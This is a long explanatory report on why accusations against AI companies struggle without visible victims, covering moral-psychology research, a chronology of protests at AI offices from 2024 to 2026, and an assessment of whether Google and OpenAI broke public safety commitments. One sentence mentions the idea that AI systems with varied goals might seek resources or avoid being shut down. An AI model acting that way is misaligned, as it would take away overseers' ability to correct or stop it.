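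Bazerman then helped rerun Study 2. Li, Moore and colleagues (2025) report in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* that their prespecified main analysis failed to reproduce the original result. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote of the 2010 paper that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them.

The failed replication repeated Study 2, which was about outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out even when luck determined the result. The original study found that people rated a decision as less ethical after bad luck, especially if they could identify the victim. The replication therefore tested the "harmless" part of the title and its connection with the "nameless" part. It did not separately test the paper's other claim, that an identifiable victim makes an act look worse whatever the outcome. FORRT's *Nameless+harmless=blameless*,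 an entry in a public catalogue of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat any of the five studies.

The failure is still limited good news for campaigners, because there is no reliable evidence that people excuse a wrongdoer whose victims are unknown and whose conduct has not yet caused harm. But this paper provides no evidence that people condemn him either.

### How much does a missing victim cost?

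Campaigners who regret having no victim to show are probably thinking of the identifiable victim effect. In its most famous demonstration, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) let people donate up to $5 of their earnings to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, compared with $1.14 among those who read statistics about hunger in Africa.

Estimates of the effect have since fallen almost to zero. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, so identification explained about 0.25% of the variation in helping. One of the largest experiments, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004.

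Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) reanalysed the same results and found signs that researchers had tended to publish the successes. After they corrected for this, the average correlation fell to 0.002, and the data were about fifteen times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. They also repeated the Rokia study with a somewhat different procedure and found no effect. Other researchers repeated a well-known experiment by Kogut and Ritov (2005), in which 120 people said how much they would give towards a drug for one sick child or for eight. The repeat had 1,835 participants, and neither the number of children nor showing their names and pictures made a detectable difference.

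These experiments suggest that a victim's name and photograph add little. But they compared a named child with anonymous ones, and every version included children in need of help, so they don't show whether AI campaigners lose anything by having no victims at all.

Research on the number of victims is also hard to apply. Kellogg School of Management (2010) describes an experiment in which people read about a financial adviser who had defrauded two or three clients, or dozens. Readers judged the fraud more harshly, and recommended a longer sentence, when there were fewer victims. The researchers thought that people find it hard to connect with a crowd. If that holds for much larger numbers, a threat to 8 billion people would provoke little anger. But a result about dozens of fraud victims may not extend to the whole human race, and the explanation resembles the one for the identifiable victim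 effect, which has not held up well.

In *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) found that people were much more willing to support reducing a risk when it threatened a large share of a group, such as most of a village rather than a few people in a country. In one of their two experiments, people were also more concerned about certain deaths than uncertain ones. Human extinction would kill everyone in the group, but its uncertainty should make people less concerned about it. Campaigners may therefore do better to spend less effort on finding somebody to photograph and more on showing that the danger is likely.

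### What people did and what came of it

*Parsing the Behavioral and Brain Mechanisms of Third-Party Punishment* treats it as well established that the offender's mental state and the severity of the harm chiefly predict how much people want to punish. People who accuse AI executives can cite the executives' own warnings as evidence of their mental state, but they have no catastrophe to cite as the harm.

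Fiery Cushman (2008), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave people short stories in which he separately varied what a character wanted, what she believed and what happened. In one, Jenny is welding metal in a sculpture class and believes that she will burn her partner's hand. In some versions he gets burned, and in others he lets go in time. Participants judged how wrong or impermissible an act was mostly by what the character believed and wanted. When they judged how much blame or punishment she deserved, they gave more weight to whether anybody got hurt.

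People may therefore agree that a company is doing wrong well before they want anyone punished for it. This suits a campaign that demands a pause, since a dangerous activity can be stopped without punishing anybody. It suits Stop AI's talk of attempted murder much less well. Jenny is an imperfect comparison, though, because she expects to burn her partner and in some versions wants to. An executive who thinks there is some chance of disaster and hopes to avoid it falls somewhere between Jenny and a person who causes harm by accident.

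The evidence for outcome bias doesn't depend on Gino's paper. Baron and Hershey (1988) asked people to evaluate a doctor's decision to perform a heart operation that killed 8 per cent of patients. People thought worse of the decision if they heard that the patient had died, although the doctor had known the same things beforehand. A larger replication by Aiyer and colleagues (2023) also found the bias. So the habit behind the philosophers' puzzle of moral luck appears to be real, and it favours AI companies as long as no catastrophe happens. Each new model released without one may make the decision to build it look more reasonable than it was.

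### Filling in the victim

There are two main accounts of how people could get angry at a wrong that has no victim. Gray, Schein and Ward argued in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014) that people understand wrongdoing as a relationship between someone who acts and someone who suffers. When people see a wrong from which nobody suffers, they imagine a victim. The researchers called this dyadic completion (a dyad is a pair).

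Researchers ran five studies of acts that many people condemn but that hurt nobody in any obvious way. In the first, participants tended to see victims in these acts, especially when they had to answer quickly, which suggests that they weren't just inventing victims to justify their disapproval. In later studies, thinking about such acts brought ideas of harm to mind and led people to perceive more suffering.

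Other psychologists, including Jonathan Haidt, think that people often condemn an act because it seems disgusting or disloyal and only look for a victim when someone asks them to explain. Either way, people can condemn an act without a real victim. Campaigners would also have an easier task than the experimenters did, because listeners can easily imagine themselves and their families as the victims of an AI catastrophe.

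But dyadic completion starts only when someone already sees a wrong. People who think building dangerous AI is immoral may readily picture those it would kill, while people who think it is an ordinary business have no reason to imagine a victim. And if harm is as central to morality as Gray and his colleagues believe, a listener who can't see any harm may decide that there is no wrong either. Dyadic completion would then help campaigners keep their supporters indignant but do little to win new ones.

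*Corporations Are Cyborgs* (Rai and Diermeier, 2015) proposes that people see companies as able to plan and choose but not to feel. On this account, anger at a wrongdoer requires only the belief that it can plan and choose, because we get angry at those who could have acted otherwise, while sympathy for a victim requires the belief that it can feel. In the paper's experiments, companies provoked anger when they did wrong but little sympathy when somebody wronged them.

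This helps to explain why the leniency that Barak-Corren and Lewinsohn-Zamir found might not extend to AI companies. A first name can remind readers that the accused is a person who might have an explanation, but a company name like "Google" probably doesn't. The same view of companies may also weaken their excuse that none of them can stop alone, because that excuse depends partly on the public seeing a company as the victim of its circumstances. This view doesn't apply to the executives, who can feel.

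Rai and Diermeier did not show that companies provoke anger when nobody has suffered. People can easily hate a company for poisoning a river, but they may not notice when it keeps its chemicals in a badly built tank.

### From the laboratory to AI companies

Real campaigns accuse companies that listeners already know, whereas the experiments on identified wrongdoers used numbers drawn from a bag. Hundreds of millions of people use products from OpenAI and Google, and many listeners already like or dislike these companies, so naming them may work better or worse than any laboratory result would suggest. Campaigners are also usually choosing between blaming a company and blaming an impersonal cause, such as competition or the technology itself, rather than between a named company and an unnamed one. The game with numbered players didn't test that choice.

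The participants in that game also knew that somebody had behaved selfishly, because they had lost their own money. Most people who hear an accusation against an AI company must first decide whether it is true. In that respect they are more like the Israeli readers given two conflicting stories, who doubted the accusation more when the accused was named.

Anger leads to punishment in the laboratory partly because participants can act on it at once. *Moral emotions as determinants of third-party punishment* found that making bystanders angry was enough to make them punish. A person who becomes angry outside OpenAI's office has no immediate way to punish the company, and she may have calmed down before the next election. Loewenstein and Small thought novelty was perhaps the most important influence on sympathy, which weakens sharply even on a second exposure to something terrible. If anger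 fades in the same way, a campaign that repeats one accusation about one future event will find it harder each year to make people angry, whereas a campaign against a polluter has new victims to talk about.

The answer may depend largely on whether listeners see themselves as victims or as bystanders. Reichstadter treats the danger itself as an injury, and so is in effect asking everybody to take the victim's role in Blanke and Twardawski's experiment. If people accept that they are in danger, a named company could give their anger a target, as a named wrongdoer did for the players who had lost money. If they don't, they remain bystanders to a quarrel between protesters and a company, and naming its chief executive may only make them wonder whether he has a point.

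## What have protesters done at AI company offices?

Campaigners have made many of their accusations at the offices of the companies they accuse. Since 2024 they have chained doors shut, sat down in entrances, held a mock trial of a company and gone on hunger strike outside. The protests have ranged in size from one man to several hundred people, which is small for a movement that believes everyone's life is at stake. No company seems to have granted a demand on the spot.

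| Date | Target | Tactic | People | Main demand | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to February 2025 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Sit-ins, chained doors | About 35 at one protest | Government closes OpenAI and bans artificial general intelligence | Several, including three on 22 February |
| 30 June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | Mock trial | Dozens | Timely safety reports | None reported |
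| From September 2025 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Hunger strike, 30 days | One | Stop developing frontier AI | None reported |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | Hunger strike | Two | Stop releasing frontier models if rivals do | None reported |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, London | March | Up to 500, by the organisers' count | Chief executives publicly support a pause | None reported |
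| 3 March 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Rally | About three dozen | No mass surveillance or autonomous weapons | None reported |
| 21 March 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, San Francisco | March | Nearly 200 | Conditional pause | None reported |
| 11 July 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, San Francisco | March | Hundreds | Conditional pause, including China | None reported |
| 10 August 2026 | OpenAI, Washington | Occupation of a lobby | Over 30 | Politicians "Dump Big Tech" | 13 |
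| 20 October 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Rally | About two dozen | Freeze development while Congress writes rules | None reported |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Blocked entrance | Over 100 | Ban on recursive self-improvement | Four |
| From 23 November 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Hunger strike | One, with others joining briefly | Any one of eight conditions | None reported |

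The arrests had more to do with protesters' tactics than their demands. Police made arrests where protesters had blocked a door or stayed in a building, while the marches, which were mostly larger, seem to have led to none.

### Blockades and occupations

Stop AI planned its first sit-in at OpenAI's gate for noon on 21 October 2024. It claimed in its press release that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of artificial general intelligence by repeatedly barricading AI offices and data centres. One of its organisers was more modest, commenting in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that a few people could be a "thorn in OpenAI's side" and attract attention, but that stopping AI would take many communities acting together.

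Stop AI kept returning to OpenAI until Saturday, 22 February 2025, when its members chained the doors of a closed office. The group had said that at least six people would risk arrest, and police arrested three for trespassing, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. "This company should not exist," Sam Kirchner said through a bullhorn that day, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. OpenAI kept operating, and the consequences lasted much longer for the protesters than for the company. A jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn sixteen months after the protest. Police arrested Guido Reichstadter again in December 2025, a day after he announced online that he would keep protesting at OpenAI, though a judge had barred him from the premises.

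The next occupation had a different target, the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. On 10 August 2026, the climate group Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT, the ChatGPT boycott campaign, brought more than 30 students into the lobby. They unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and held signs saying "OpenAI bought my Senator". *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police ended the occupation after two hours and arrested 13 people for unlawful entry. The building was well chosen, because the students' complaint was partly about political money and OpenAI's lobbyists work there.

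Four days later, protesters in a much more cheerful mood entered the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle. *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* (Bishop, 2026) describes hot pink "AI agent" vests, balloons and a chorus of "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI".

The blockade of Anthropic on 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading, drew a larger crowd. Around noon, dozens of people sat or stood in the doorway, and private security guards could not persuade them to leave, according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026) reported at least four people in handcuffs by 2.30 pm, including Reichstadter. A police lieutenant told Pho that officers would give all four a ticket and a court date and release them.

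KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that the protesters included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned as an Anthropic researcher in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives". His time at Anthropic doesn't prove that the company is dangerous, but it makes him harder to dismiss as someone who doesn't understand what happens inside.

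### Hunger strikes

A hunger strike gives the campaign a visibly suffering person, which an accusation about a future catastrophe otherwise lacks. Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic in September 2025 and delivered a letter asking Dario Amodei to stop developing frontier AI. "We are in an emergency," he wrote in a statement reproduced in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*. Futurism reported that his strike lasted 30 days.

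Reichstadter's example inspired Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, to begin a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. They stopped well before Reichstadter did. Trazzi also made a smaller demand, that Demis Hassabis say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same.

Elliot Callender began his hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026, four days after the blockade. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four-day fast, and several others joined him for a Thanksgiving without food, which *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) called a "non-meal". Pho found Callender still fasting on 2 December, and there seems to be no report since then that he has stopped.

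He has been open about expecting to win through bad publicity. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes him as writing that it "would be bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go for more than 40 days. Anthropic did not cause his hunger, but it could end it by meeting one of his conditions, and he hopes the company will look worse each day it doesn't.

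Callender's hunger strike puts less pressure on Anthropic than some earlier hunger strikes put on their targets. The British suffragettes who refused food from 1909 onward were in prison, so the government had to release them, force-feed them or let them die in its custody. Anthropic is not holding Callender, so it can leave him to decide whether to keep fasting.

A commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic* made a similar objection in 2025. The commenter argued that a hunger strike can coerce somebody or attract attention, but that Reichstadter's could not coerce Anthropic and would probably attract only people who already agreed with him. The commenter was right about coercion, since Anthropic did not stop developing frontier AI, but was perhaps too pessimistic about the value of the attention. The strike reached Trazzi, who already agreed with Reichstadter and went on to organise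 two of the larger marches of 2026.

A hunger strike has a more basic weakness as an accusation. Going thirty days without food is good evidence that a man sincerely believes AI will kill everyone, but not that he is right. He also chose to suffer, so his suffering can't serve as an example of the suffering he is warning about.

### Marches and rallies

Marches have drawn the largest crowds, and people can join them without risking jail or their health. In February 2026, up to 500 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the organisers' figure reported in Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*.

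Nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco on 21 March, more than the 140 or so that Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, had expected. They started at Anthropic, which had recently removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy, and went on to OpenAI and xAI. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history, but a march on 11 July was probably bigger. Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, reported that hundreds of people walked from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind with banners such as "AI IS NOT INEVITABLE".

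A protest route past three companies suits the demand for a conditional pause, because protesters can make the same request to all three chief executives on the same afternoon. It is also somewhat fairer than a blockade of one office, which can suggest that only that company is to blame.

The "Freeze AI Now" rally of 20 October drew much smaller crowds at each location. About two dozen people stood outside OpenAI while others rallied in 50 American cities and on college campuses. The organiser, Irreplaceable, directed the rally at Congress. KQED reported signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech".

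### What the office adds

Nobody can see the risk of human extinction, and a data centre training a dangerous model would look the same as one training a safe model. The data centre may also be hundreds of miles from the company's headquarters. But an office has an address, a front door and people going in and out. Protesters can stand there, reporters can photograph them, and the company has to respond if they block the door.

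But very little of the alleged wrong is visible at these offices. When four Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, in 1960, the staff's refusal to serve them was itself the injustice, and everyone in the shop could see it. Outside an AI company, onlookers see engineers arriving for work, so the protesters have to describe the alleged wrong. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who helped block Anthropic's entrance on Howard Street, told reporters, "This is a crime scene." She meant that Anthropic was the company closest to recursive self-improvement.

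Protesting at a company's office, rather than against "the AI race" in general, also gives protesters and reporters someone to ask for a reply. Reichstadter, for example, could deliver a letter to Amodei. If the company doesn't reply, reporters can include that in their stories. OpenAI did not respond when KQED asked about the blockades in 2025, or when Platformer asked about the March 2026 rally. Platformer's reporter saw people who appeared to be OpenAI employees walk past that rally without making eye contact, while protesters chanted "Quit your job!" and chalked it on the street.

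Anthropic has discussed the danger more openly, but it doesn't seem to have treated the protesters as partners in that discussion. The day before the November blockade, the journalist Jasmine Sun reported that Amodei had urged his staff to stop listening to outside activists. He argued that Anthropic could pace itself without giving up its position, according to the passage quoted in *The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026). At the door, Anthropic's security guards responded to the protesters first, and then the police did.

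This silence is not surprising. A company that negotiated with each hunger striker would soon attract more, and an executive may reasonably think that a few dozen people outside its office have no special claim to decide what the company builds. The protesters can at best show that some of the public objects.

In June 2026, a group of developers and researchers organized a protest in support of Anthropic, inviting people to the plaza outside its office to oppose a federal restriction on two of its models. Chintapalli's event page, *Free Fable Protest*, lists 34 attendees, about as many as came to some of the protests against OpenAI.

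### What a company could grant

Protesters' demands have ranged from things a company could do the same day to things no company could do. Callender's list included both kinds. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists his eight conditions, any one of which would end his fast.

Anthropic could meet two of the eight conditions on its own. It could put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or it could halt all its AI research and training and spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty. Two more depend on governments. They could ratify a treaty that stops further AI development, or California or the federal government could order a halt to recursive self-improvement at home. The other four have little to do with Anthropic's decisions. Callender would stop if he found a better use for his time, if somebody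 produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, or if his health fell below limits he had set.

The warning is the cleverest of these demands. It would cost almost nothing to print, and anybody could check whether Anthropic had done it. The company would also struggle to call it false, because its share prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Pho noted. Callender is in effect asking Anthropic to tell its customers what it has told its investors. (He wants more than a slogan, including an explanation of why AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to acquire resources or avoid being shut down.)

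A company will still hesitate to print the word "kill" on its product when its competitors don't. The warning would not make the product safer. If Anthropic agreed, Callender would move on to OpenAI with the same demand, and both companies could keep building AI.

The conditional pause doesn't fit neatly into either kind of demand. Any chief executive could make the promise alone, but nobody would have to act on it until every rival had promised too. In ABC7 News' *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, Trazzi said, "Once we have everyone agreeing on this conditional pause, I think we can enforce" it. That leaves unclear who would do the enforcing. Companies would need some way to check that a competitor had stopped, and probably a government to punish one that hadn't.

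By July, Trazzi had added China to the condition, and he insisted that an executive who merely "expects" to pause has not made a commitment. Including China makes the promise more realistic, since American companies often cite Chinese competition as their reason for continuing. It also makes the promise easier to make, because an executive who doubts that China will ever stop can agree without expecting to have to pause.

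Other protesters have asked for things that only the state can do. According to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, Stop AI wanted American officials to close OpenAI and every rival working on artificial general intelligence, and to outlaw the technology for good. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, said at the November protest that the next step was for governments to intervene. After Amodei and Sam Altman had both called for government help in slowing frontier AI development, Trazzi announced a march from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to City Hall, to ask San Francisco to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city. Even a willing mayor would have trouble making that pause effective, since the companies could move the work elsewhere.

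Protesters take such demands to company offices partly because quoting executives' own warnings has more force there than outside a legislature, and partly for publicity. But when a protest's real audience is Congress, the company's response can't show whether the protest succeeded, which makes it hard for protesters to know when to stop.

### More causes at the same door

Protesters who warn of AI catastrophe have usually raised other issues too. When PauseAI and a group called No AGI protested at OpenAI's office in February 2024, they demanded that the company stop working with the Pentagon and stop pursuing artificial general intelligence, according to Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI / No AGI Protest @ OpenAI San Francisco*. Stop AI later took up the case of Suchir Balaji, a researcher who had publicly accused OpenAI of breaking copyright law and who was found dead at home. Golden Gate Xpress'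 *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji* reports that about 35 people at one protest called for a federal investigation. The San Francisco medical examiner had ruled the death a suicide, but the protesters doubted it. They had a particular person to mourn, though his complaint was about copyright rather than extinction.

The protesters' concerns became much broader in 2026. The rally of 3 March was a response to OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, and the chants were about robot war and surveillance, but Platformer also found people worried about jobs, education, electricity, water and billionaires. David Krueger, the AI researcher who later spoke at the November protest, told the crowd that AI "will kill everybody". He wanted a "broad anti-AI coalition". Platformer's reporter doubted that one existed, since the protesters agreed on little except their dislike of what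 OpenAI had done.

Some of the protesters were not against AI. Most of those the reporter spoke to used it regularly, and several were loyal Anthropic customers. One software engineer had come mainly because he thought the Pentagon was trying to crush Anthropic. Eight months later, other campaigners sat in the doorway of Anthropic's office.

By July, the organisers were relying on this breadth. Thirteen groups had joined the march, and Trazzi quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants came from "random anti-data-center-type groups". Alexander thought the march basically had to work that way. At the Washington occupation in August, the student organiser Raya Gupta spoke about jobs after college, clean drinking water and elections that Big Tech had bought.

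Protesters made very different complaints at the two protests on 19 November. While the crowd in San Francisco called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, other protesters rushed the door of the Nasdaq exchange in New York, and police arrested at least four of them too. Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*, reports that the New York organisers feared for the pension funds that would end up holding Anthropic's shares. One person facing arrest accused AI companies of taking water for data centres and of profiting from "atrocities committed by ICE", the US immigration enforcement agency, and by the military. That protester also demanded a freeze on reckless AI development. But someone who read only about the New York protest would have learned nothing about extinction, only that protesters objected to Anthropic as an investment and as a military contractor.

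A freeze is the demand that these groups can most easily share, since it would slow data centre construction, job losses and any progress towards catastrophe. This helps people who fear extinction, because a law passed to protect water supplies would still stop a training run if it stopped the data centre. The risk is that a company or a politician settles the other complaints separately. Within days of announcing its Pentagon deal, OpenAI was reportedly trying to add safeguards to the contract after an earlier attempt had failed to reassure the public. This was the closest any company came to making a concession around the time of these protests, and it did not address the danger Krueger was describing.

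It isn't clear that more causes bring more people to a given office, either. Only about two dozen people came to OpenAI for the broad rally in October, compared with more than 100 for the narrow one at Anthropic in November. The comparison is rough, because the October protesters were spread over 50 cities and the November ones had the largest share offering in history to attract reporters. Still, the November protest was organised in a couple of days around a fairly technical demand, which suggests that concern about catastrophe can draw a small crowd without much help from other causes, such as opposition to data centres.

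A narrow message can be hard for outsiders to understand. Karthik Tadepalli, who thought the November protest was encouraging but much too friendly to Anthropic, noticed signs that only insiders would understand. One read "What did METR see?", a reference to an organisation that tests AI models. When a speaker ended with "shut it down!", the crowd cheered, and the speaker hurried back to the microphone to explain that "it" meant recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli thought the protest would look like a family squabble to a reporter. Another sign told Anthropic, "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". Readers would recognise this as a serious accusation only if they knew what the company had promised.

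## Do the charges of broken promises hold up?

It is hard to check whether Anthropic broke a promise to stay behind the frontier, because it doesn't seem to have published one, and its accusers mostly rely on what they remember its founders saying in private. Campaigners can make a much stronger case from a written commitment, because it has a date and exact words, and if a company has broken it, the wrong has already happened.

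A broken promise may have victims, in a modest sense. During Britain's 2024 election campaign, Peter Kyle said he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. He became the minister responsible for technology, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI. TIME pointed out that, without binding rules, lawmakers and the public have had to learn about AI's risks largely through voluntary pledges. If a government accepts a company's promise in place of a law, the people the law would have protected lose something when the company breaks that promise.

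But a broken promise is a poor measure of danger, because a company can publish its paperwork late for a harmless model or keep every promise while building a deadly one.

### Why people mind hypocrisy

People seem to judge a wrong more harshly when the wrongdoer has preached against it. Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and Rand argued in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017) that the preaching is a false signal, which makes the speaker look more virtuous than they are. In their first experiment, 619 people read stories about wrongs such as cheating in a chemistry exam. Readers thought better of a character who condemned the wrong only when they had no information about how that character behaved. In a second experiment, condemning a wrong improved a character's reputation more than denying having done it.

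In later experiments, participants had a lower opinion of someone who illegally downloaded music after condemning it than of someone who did so after denying that they did it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. Participants judged "honest hypocrites", who condemned a wrong but admitted that they sometimes committed it, no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. Admitting to a different, equally serious wrong didn't improve participants' opinion of a hypocrite.

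These stories were about individuals judging other people, not companies making promises. A pledge to test AI models is more like denying one's own wrongdoing than condemning other people's, so breaking it may provoke less anger. The theory better fits an executive who warns that careless AI development could be catastrophic and is then careless. The results also suggest that people will forgive a company more readily if it admits to dropping a promise than if it insists it has kept it.

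### What Google signed

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, agreed to voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. The text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs, some much firmer than others.

Under paragraph I, companies assess a model's risks before deploying it. They "should also consider" outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent testers or their home governments. In paragraph VII, companies promise public transparency, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Paragraph VIII is firmer, because companies must explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and others are involved in assessing the risks of their models, even if nobody was involved.

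The companies also agreed to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. None of these passages sets a deadline. The introduction even lets a company's approach "evolve", provided the company publicly explains why.

### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

The accusation against Google depends on what the company disclosed and when. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* gives a timeline, and TIME and Google's own documents add to it.

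| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model with no safety report, and within days offered it to all free users |
| 2 April | Told reporters that it had tested the model before release and that a report was forthcoming |
| 3 April | Explained that the report was missing because the release was experimental |
| 16 April | Published a short model card, the document in which it describes a model and its safety tests |
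| 28 April | Added results on dangerous capabilities and mentioned unnamed outside testers |
| Late June | Published a longer technical report, still without naming the testers |
| 29 August | Named three outside testers and said a British government institute had received the model after its release |

The first model card contained very little about catastrophic risk. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) listed tests under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, which covers dangers such as help with biological weapons, but gave no results. It did report that the model broke content rules slightly less often than an older one. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the documentation "meager" and suspected that Google hadn't finished testing before the release. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan,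 2025) includes Google's reply that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

Google's later wording does little to settle Bankston's suspicion. In the April card, the company wrote that its evaluations "were held prior to release", but those words are missing from the version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) updated on 9 May. There, Google explains that tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any of Google's critical danger levels. When Google tested Gemini 2.5 itself, the model had not reached any of those levels, but it had crossed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks. This does not prove that Google released the model untested, but it leaves open the possibility that Google finished the most important tests after the public had the model.

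The technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes outside testing, also of a later version, dated 6 May. The testers came from civil society and commercial organisations, and the report mentions no government testers. Their findings were fairly reassuring. One group, for example, found the model's advice on chemical and biological attacks too general to be much use to an attacker.

### The lawmakers' letter and Google's reply

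PauseAI had already held a mock trial of Google over this in June. Its volunteers then emailed members of Parliament, and on 29 August it published PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). Press reports counted 60 parliamentarians among the signatories, but PauseAI's page lists 63, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. The signatories accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust" and demanded that it treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and state for each model which governments and independent groups had tested it and when.

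The lawmakers also reminded Hassabis that leading researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 per cent or more. That risk was their reason for caring about the offence, which was late and incomplete paperwork.

Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Google also said that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing the model in March. Google described the checks as part of its "development process", and most people would assume that such checks happen before hundreds of millions of people can use the product.

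The accusation under paragraph VIII holds up best. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, wrote in April that Google had not answered when they asked whether the British or American institute had evaluated the model. Google answered about the British institute more than four months later. It could argue that paragraph VIII sets no deadline and asks only for a general account of its testing, which the technical report partly supplied. That would make it a small breach that Google has since largely repaired, but it is hard to see how declining to answer was consistent with a promise to explain.

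The complaint about the late report is fair, but the Seoul text supports it less well, because Google did publish a report and had set no date for it. Still, people want a safety report so that they can judge a model before relying on it, and a month is a long time for a product with so many users. The excuse that the model was experimental is weak, because the commitments contain no exemption for experiments. They apply to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and Transformer noted that Google was calling Gemini 2.5 Pro "state-of-the-art".

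The claim that Google had to let outsiders test the model before release is the weakest of the three. Paragraph I uses the words "should" and "as appropriate", and the home government it mentions is that of the country where a company has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. Google had let the British institute test earlier Gemini models, so stopping was a step backwards, but the company had never promised to continue. In its own analysis, PauseAI accused Google of violating only the "spirit" of paragraph I.

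It would be fair to charge Google with publishing its safety results late and avoiding a question it had promised to answer. That is a real failing, but much smaller than a reader of the letter might expect.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) made an unusually specific pledge of computing power: "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The company called the new team its main bet but expected "many teams to contribute".

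The team lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. The article appeared on the day OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments. Tech Brew reported that a New Yorker investigation in April 2026 put the team's share at about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

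OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. People often shorten this to "20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power", which is much more than the company offered. If its capacity has since grown tenfold, 20 per cent of the old total is only 2 per cent of the new one. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or very little until the fourth year. The four years do not end until July 2027.

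OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi quotes a defence from an employee who posts as roon and works on alignment, the research meant to make AI do what people intend. Roon wrote that the alignment team is "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs at OpenAI" and does much the same work as Superalignment did. If roon is right, OpenAI may yet meet the pledge, or may already have done so. thezvi still thinks the company has not honoured its commitments.

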